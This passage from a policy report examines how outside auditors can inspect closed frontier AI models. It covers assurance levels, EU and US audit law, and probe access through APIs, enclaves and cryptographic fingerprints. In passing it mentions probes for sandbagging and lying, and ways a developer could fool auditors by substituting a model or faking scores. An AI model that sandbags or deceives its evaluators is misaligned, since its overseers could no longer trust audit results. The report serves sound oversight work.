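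Some reasons for refusing access are less defensible. An audit can expose poor performance or careless risk management, which damages a company's reputation and may make it liable. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company that refuses is protecting a secret or hiding a flaw. Casper and colleagues therefore want someone to adjudicate disputed requests, and Brundage and colleagues would let auditors draw negative conclusions when a company refuses without adequate justification.

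### Four levels of assurance

Not every audit needs the deepest access. Brundage and colleagues, including Casper, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. Their cost figures are loose estimates, and the dates in the last column are their expectations as of January 2026.

| Level | Typical length | Access to models | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
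| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API for several versions, with chains of thought and logits; safety filters can be turned off | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; all safeguards removable | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, plus training data | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
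| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Inspection of weights and deployment settings, with tamper-evident records and hardware checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Full white-box access comes only at AAL-3, which they consider very difficult at present. The term "grey-box" is as vague here as elsewhere, but their methods for AAL-2 include using model internals to look for sandbagging, so an auditor at that level should be able to run probes on at least some systems. Even AAL-1 might allow a crude probe, since an auditor could use the logits in place of the last internal state if "logits" means the complete list.

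The levels also differ in how much the auditor trusts the company. At AAL-1, the auditor mostly accepts the company's statements. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but assumes the company isn't actively deceptive. An AAL-3 audit should catch most concealment. AAL-4 is for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety, where the audit must catch even a determined and well-funded cheat.

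By this measure, most recent audits were limited. METR's study of four developers had roughly AAL-1 model access, and SecureBio's four days with Astra were too short to meet even AAL-1.

### European law

The EU's AI Act contains the strongest right of access. *Article 92* lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose AI model to investigate systemic risks, or to check whether the provider complies with the Act when the information already gathered is insufficient. The Commission can do the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts, and it can fine a provider that refuses access. *Article 92* came into force on 2 August 2026.

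The article mentions only APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means", which left open whether an evaluator could run a probe. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, specifies that access may include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" while someone interacts with it. The regulation doesn't define "system state", but the natural reading includes internal states, which amnesic probing and steering modify. Access may also match or exceed what the provider's own employees have.

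Other provisions deal with practical obstacles. The Commission can set minimum speeds, so a provider can't comply by offering an API that is too slow to use. It can also require the provider to switch off logs of the evaluators' activity where necessary, which stops the provider from learning the tests but also makes it harder to notice someone copying the model's weights.

The right belongs to the Commission, not to researchers in general. Experts can apply through a public call or come from the Act's scientific panel, and the Commission examines any contracts they had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must keep what they learn confidential. The access requested must also suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a provider could argue that answering a particular question doesn't require access to the weights.

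The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased research model, so the Commission might not have been able to demand access to it.

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, agree to have independent evaluators of their choice assess models that pose systemic risks. There are exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for cases where the company can't find a qualified evaluator. For research after release, signatories also agree to give some evaluators, again of their choice, free access to the model's most capable version, its chains of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards. This access would help evaluators provoke bad behaviour, but it isn't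 enough to run a probe.

### American laws and bills

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It doesn't require an outside audit, so it gives auditors no right of access. Two other California bills from 2025 dealt more with who should audit than with what auditors could see. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, with some legal protection for certified developers, and AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors.

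Illinois went further with SB 315, now law as the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. From 1 January 2028, developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" to check that the developer complies with the law, including by following its own risk framework. The developer may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking.

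It is unclear whether "materials" includes internal states. If a developer's framework relied on a probe to catch requests for weapons, an auditor could reasonably ask for that probe's scores on a set of test prompts, but if the framework didn't mention probes, the developer could answer that the audit doesn't need them. A developer can therefore influence what its auditor may see through the promises it makes in its framework.

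The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) proposes two kinds of outside review. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would undergo a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois. The largest companies, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would have to retain a licensed verification organisation, which would judge whether their safeguards are good enough and report at least every six months.

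Under the bill, auditors and verifiers would both have access to "systems" and staff as well as records. The bill defines "model weight", but its access clauses never use the term. Verifiers have a stronger case for seeing internal states than ordinary auditors, because judging whether a safeguard is adequate can require more evidence than checking whether a company has followed its own plan. Security rules for verifiers would have to be "narrowly tailored", and the verifier's report would have to describe any important limit on access. In OpenAI's monitoring pilot, by contrast, the evaluators couldn't independently disclose redactions.

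The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the sponsors' summary, differs slightly from the bill's text. The summary describes access "at any time" to unredacted materials, records and assessments for verifiers, while the bill provides timely access on request and also covers systems and personnel. The summary also describes a duty to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

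According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the bill went to two House committees on 23 July 2026. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, its lead sponsor, says the bill would create a single national standard and prevent a patchwork of state rules. Illinois law already lets developers comply by following a federal law that the state recognises as equivalent. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the idea of mandatory independent audits. This endorsement doesn't commit the company to sharing its models' internal states, which the bill doesn't explicitly require.

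| Law or bill | Who may look | Weights or internal states | First access |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission and experts it appoints | Weights named; "system state" probably covers internal states | August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | No mandatory auditor | No | – |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor the developer hires | Not named; "materials" | January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, audit | An independent auditor the developer hires | Not named; "systems" | One year after enactment |
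| FRONTIER Act, verification | A licensed organisation the developer retains | Not named; "systems" | Within a year of the first suitable licence |

A separate, stronger proposal in Congress would require developers to provide code, training data, weights and architectural details on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That would settle what evaluators may see, but it would also put copies of the weights outside the company, which developers fear most.

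### Access without handing over the model

An auditor can use a model's internal states without having a copy of its weights. Casper and colleagues discuss doing this through APIs and secure rooms, and Brundage and colleagues add secure enclaves and cryptographic records. The arrangements below differ in what leaves the developer's machines and in what the auditor has to take on trust.

| Arrangement | What leaves the developer's machines | What the auditor must trust | Publicly known use on a closed frontier model |
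|---|---|---|---|
| API for internal states | Chosen internal states | That they come from the right model | None |
| Auditor's probe run by the developer | Scores | That the developer ran the right model and probe | None, although developers run their own probes |
| Secure enclave | A result that both sides agreed on | The chip, the shared software and the choice of model | None; one trial on small systems |
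| Cryptographic proof | A fingerprint of the model and a proof | The proof software, and anything the fingerprint leaves out | None |

### Sending out chosen internal states

With an activation API, the auditor sends a prompt and specifies a layer and a token position. The developer's server runs the model and returns a copy of its internal state at that point. The auditor repeats this for a set of labelled prompts, then uses an ordinary computer to train a probe on the returned states. The auditor can reuse the same states to train many different probes.

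The weights stay on the server, but the developer has to limit what the states reveal, for example by capping the number of vectors it returns. In Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection task, 100 transcripts and one hidden layer were enough for good results. A cap of a few hundred vectors could therefore permit a useful probe while staying far below the 4,096 pairs needed to solve for one large matrix. The cap has to apply to vectors rather than prompts, because one long prompt contains thousands of tokens, each with its own vector.

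The server could also compress each state before sending it, as Goyal and colleagues did. If the API returned vectors of the same length for every model, that length would no longer reveal a model's width. Compression would make simple lies only slightly harder to detect, but it might have a larger effect on detecting subtler properties, so an auditor would want to test this on open-weight models first.

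This arrangement doesn't prove that the states are real, because a developer could run the prompts through a better-behaved model and return that model's states. The auditor could use the test that Fang and colleagues designed for resellers to compare the accompanying text with answers from the public product, or could compare the text with the statistical signatures that Brundage and colleagues propose for AAL-2. Either check would catch a careless substitution, but not a developer that returned the right text with the wrong states.

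### Running the auditor's probe on the developer's machines

The developer can keep the internal states too and release only the probe's scores. Casper and colleagues describe a way to prepare for this, in which the auditor gets full access to a mock version of the model and data, writes the tests there and submits them to run on the real ones. An open-weight model could serve as the mock. A full audit might go as follows:

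1. The auditor writes the probing software and tries it on an open-weight model.
2. The developer checks that the software doesn't send out anything except scores.
3. The developer runs the auditor's labelled training prompts through the closed model, and the software fits a probe to the resulting states. (A portable probe would reduce the need for labelled training prompts from that model.)
4. The developer runs a second set of prompts, whose labels the auditor has kept secret.
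5. The auditor receives one score per prompt and computes the AUROC and error rates.

Scores carry too little information to make stealing a model through them practical. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights of two bytes each, or 200 gigabytes. An audit that returns 5,000 two-byte scores releases 10 kilobytes. Even if the auditor's software secretly packed pieces of the weights into the scores, a complete copy would take 20 million such audits. An API that returned 5,000 uncompressed states, each with 8,192 two-byte numbers, would release about 82 megabytes, over 8,000 times as much. The developer still has to check the auditor's software, because small secrets, such as the number of layers, would fit into 10 kilobytes.

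However, the developer sees the auditor's prompts, so it could guess many of the secret labels or train a later model to do well on those prompts. It could also invent the scores. An auditor on site could watch the run, which would make cheating harder but not impossible. This is still the most practical arrangement for a first measurement of how well probes find false answers in a closed model, because it needs no new hardware or cryptography and addresses the developers' strongest objection.

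### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a chip whose memory is encrypted, so that even the owner of the computer can't read it. Before receiving any secrets, the chip produces a signed statement identifying the software it is running. The developer and the auditor check that this is the software they agreed on. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted tests. The software runs the model on the tests, fits or applies the probe, and releases only the agreed result.

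This hides the weights from the auditor and the tests from the developer, who therefore can't prepare a model for them. Both have to trust the chip's manufacturer, because a flaw in the chip's design could expose the weights and the tests. They also have to trust the agreed software, which may be long and complicated.

Brundage and colleagues report a trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tested PySyft, software from OpenMined, with enclaves on Nvidia's H100 chips. The trial used only small systems that weren't in production. It shows that the software and enclaves can work together, but a frontier model runs across many chips, and every connection between them needs protection too.

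An enclave can prove which software ran, but by itself it can't prove that the developer loaded the model the public uses. The developer could submit a safer version for the audit while customers use a different one.

### Proving that the audited model is the deployed one

A cryptographic hash can close part of this gap. It turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing a single weight gives a different fingerprint, and nobody can recover the weights from the fingerprint. The developer publishes the fingerprint of its deployed model, and the auditor, or an enclave, computes the fingerprint of the model under audit. If the two fingerprints match, the weights are the same.

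Proving that the public product uses those weights is harder. If the product runs in an enclave, the chip can sign each answer together with the fingerprint. The alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical certificate that the answer is the correct result of running the fingerprinted weights on the prompt. Anyone can check the certificate without learning the weights. But it has to cover every step of running the model, which for a large model means billions of multiplications per token, and producing it takes far more computation than producing the answer.

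Checking a random sample of answers would require fewer proofs. Suppose a developer secretly used a different model for 1% of its answers, and an auditor demanded proofs for 300 answers chosen at random after the product had given them. The chance of missing every answer from the other model would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The developer would have to store enough data to prove any answer later, which again raises the problem of user privacy.

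A match would also verify only what went into the fingerprint. The same weights can behave differently with another system prompt or safety filter, and storing them at lower precision changes the fingerprint even if behaviour hardly changes. For a match to confirm a misuse probe's published error rate, the fingerprint would have to include the probe's weights and threshold as well as the model. Developers would need to publish a new fingerprint for each of their frequent product updates, and auditors would have to decide which changes are large enough to require a new audit.

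Brundage and colleagues reserve the most demanding versions of these checks for AAL-4, which they consider infeasible today. They want companies and governments to pay for research and early trials. Until the tools for these checks exist, auditors will have to rely on spot checks and on penalties for developers that lie to them.
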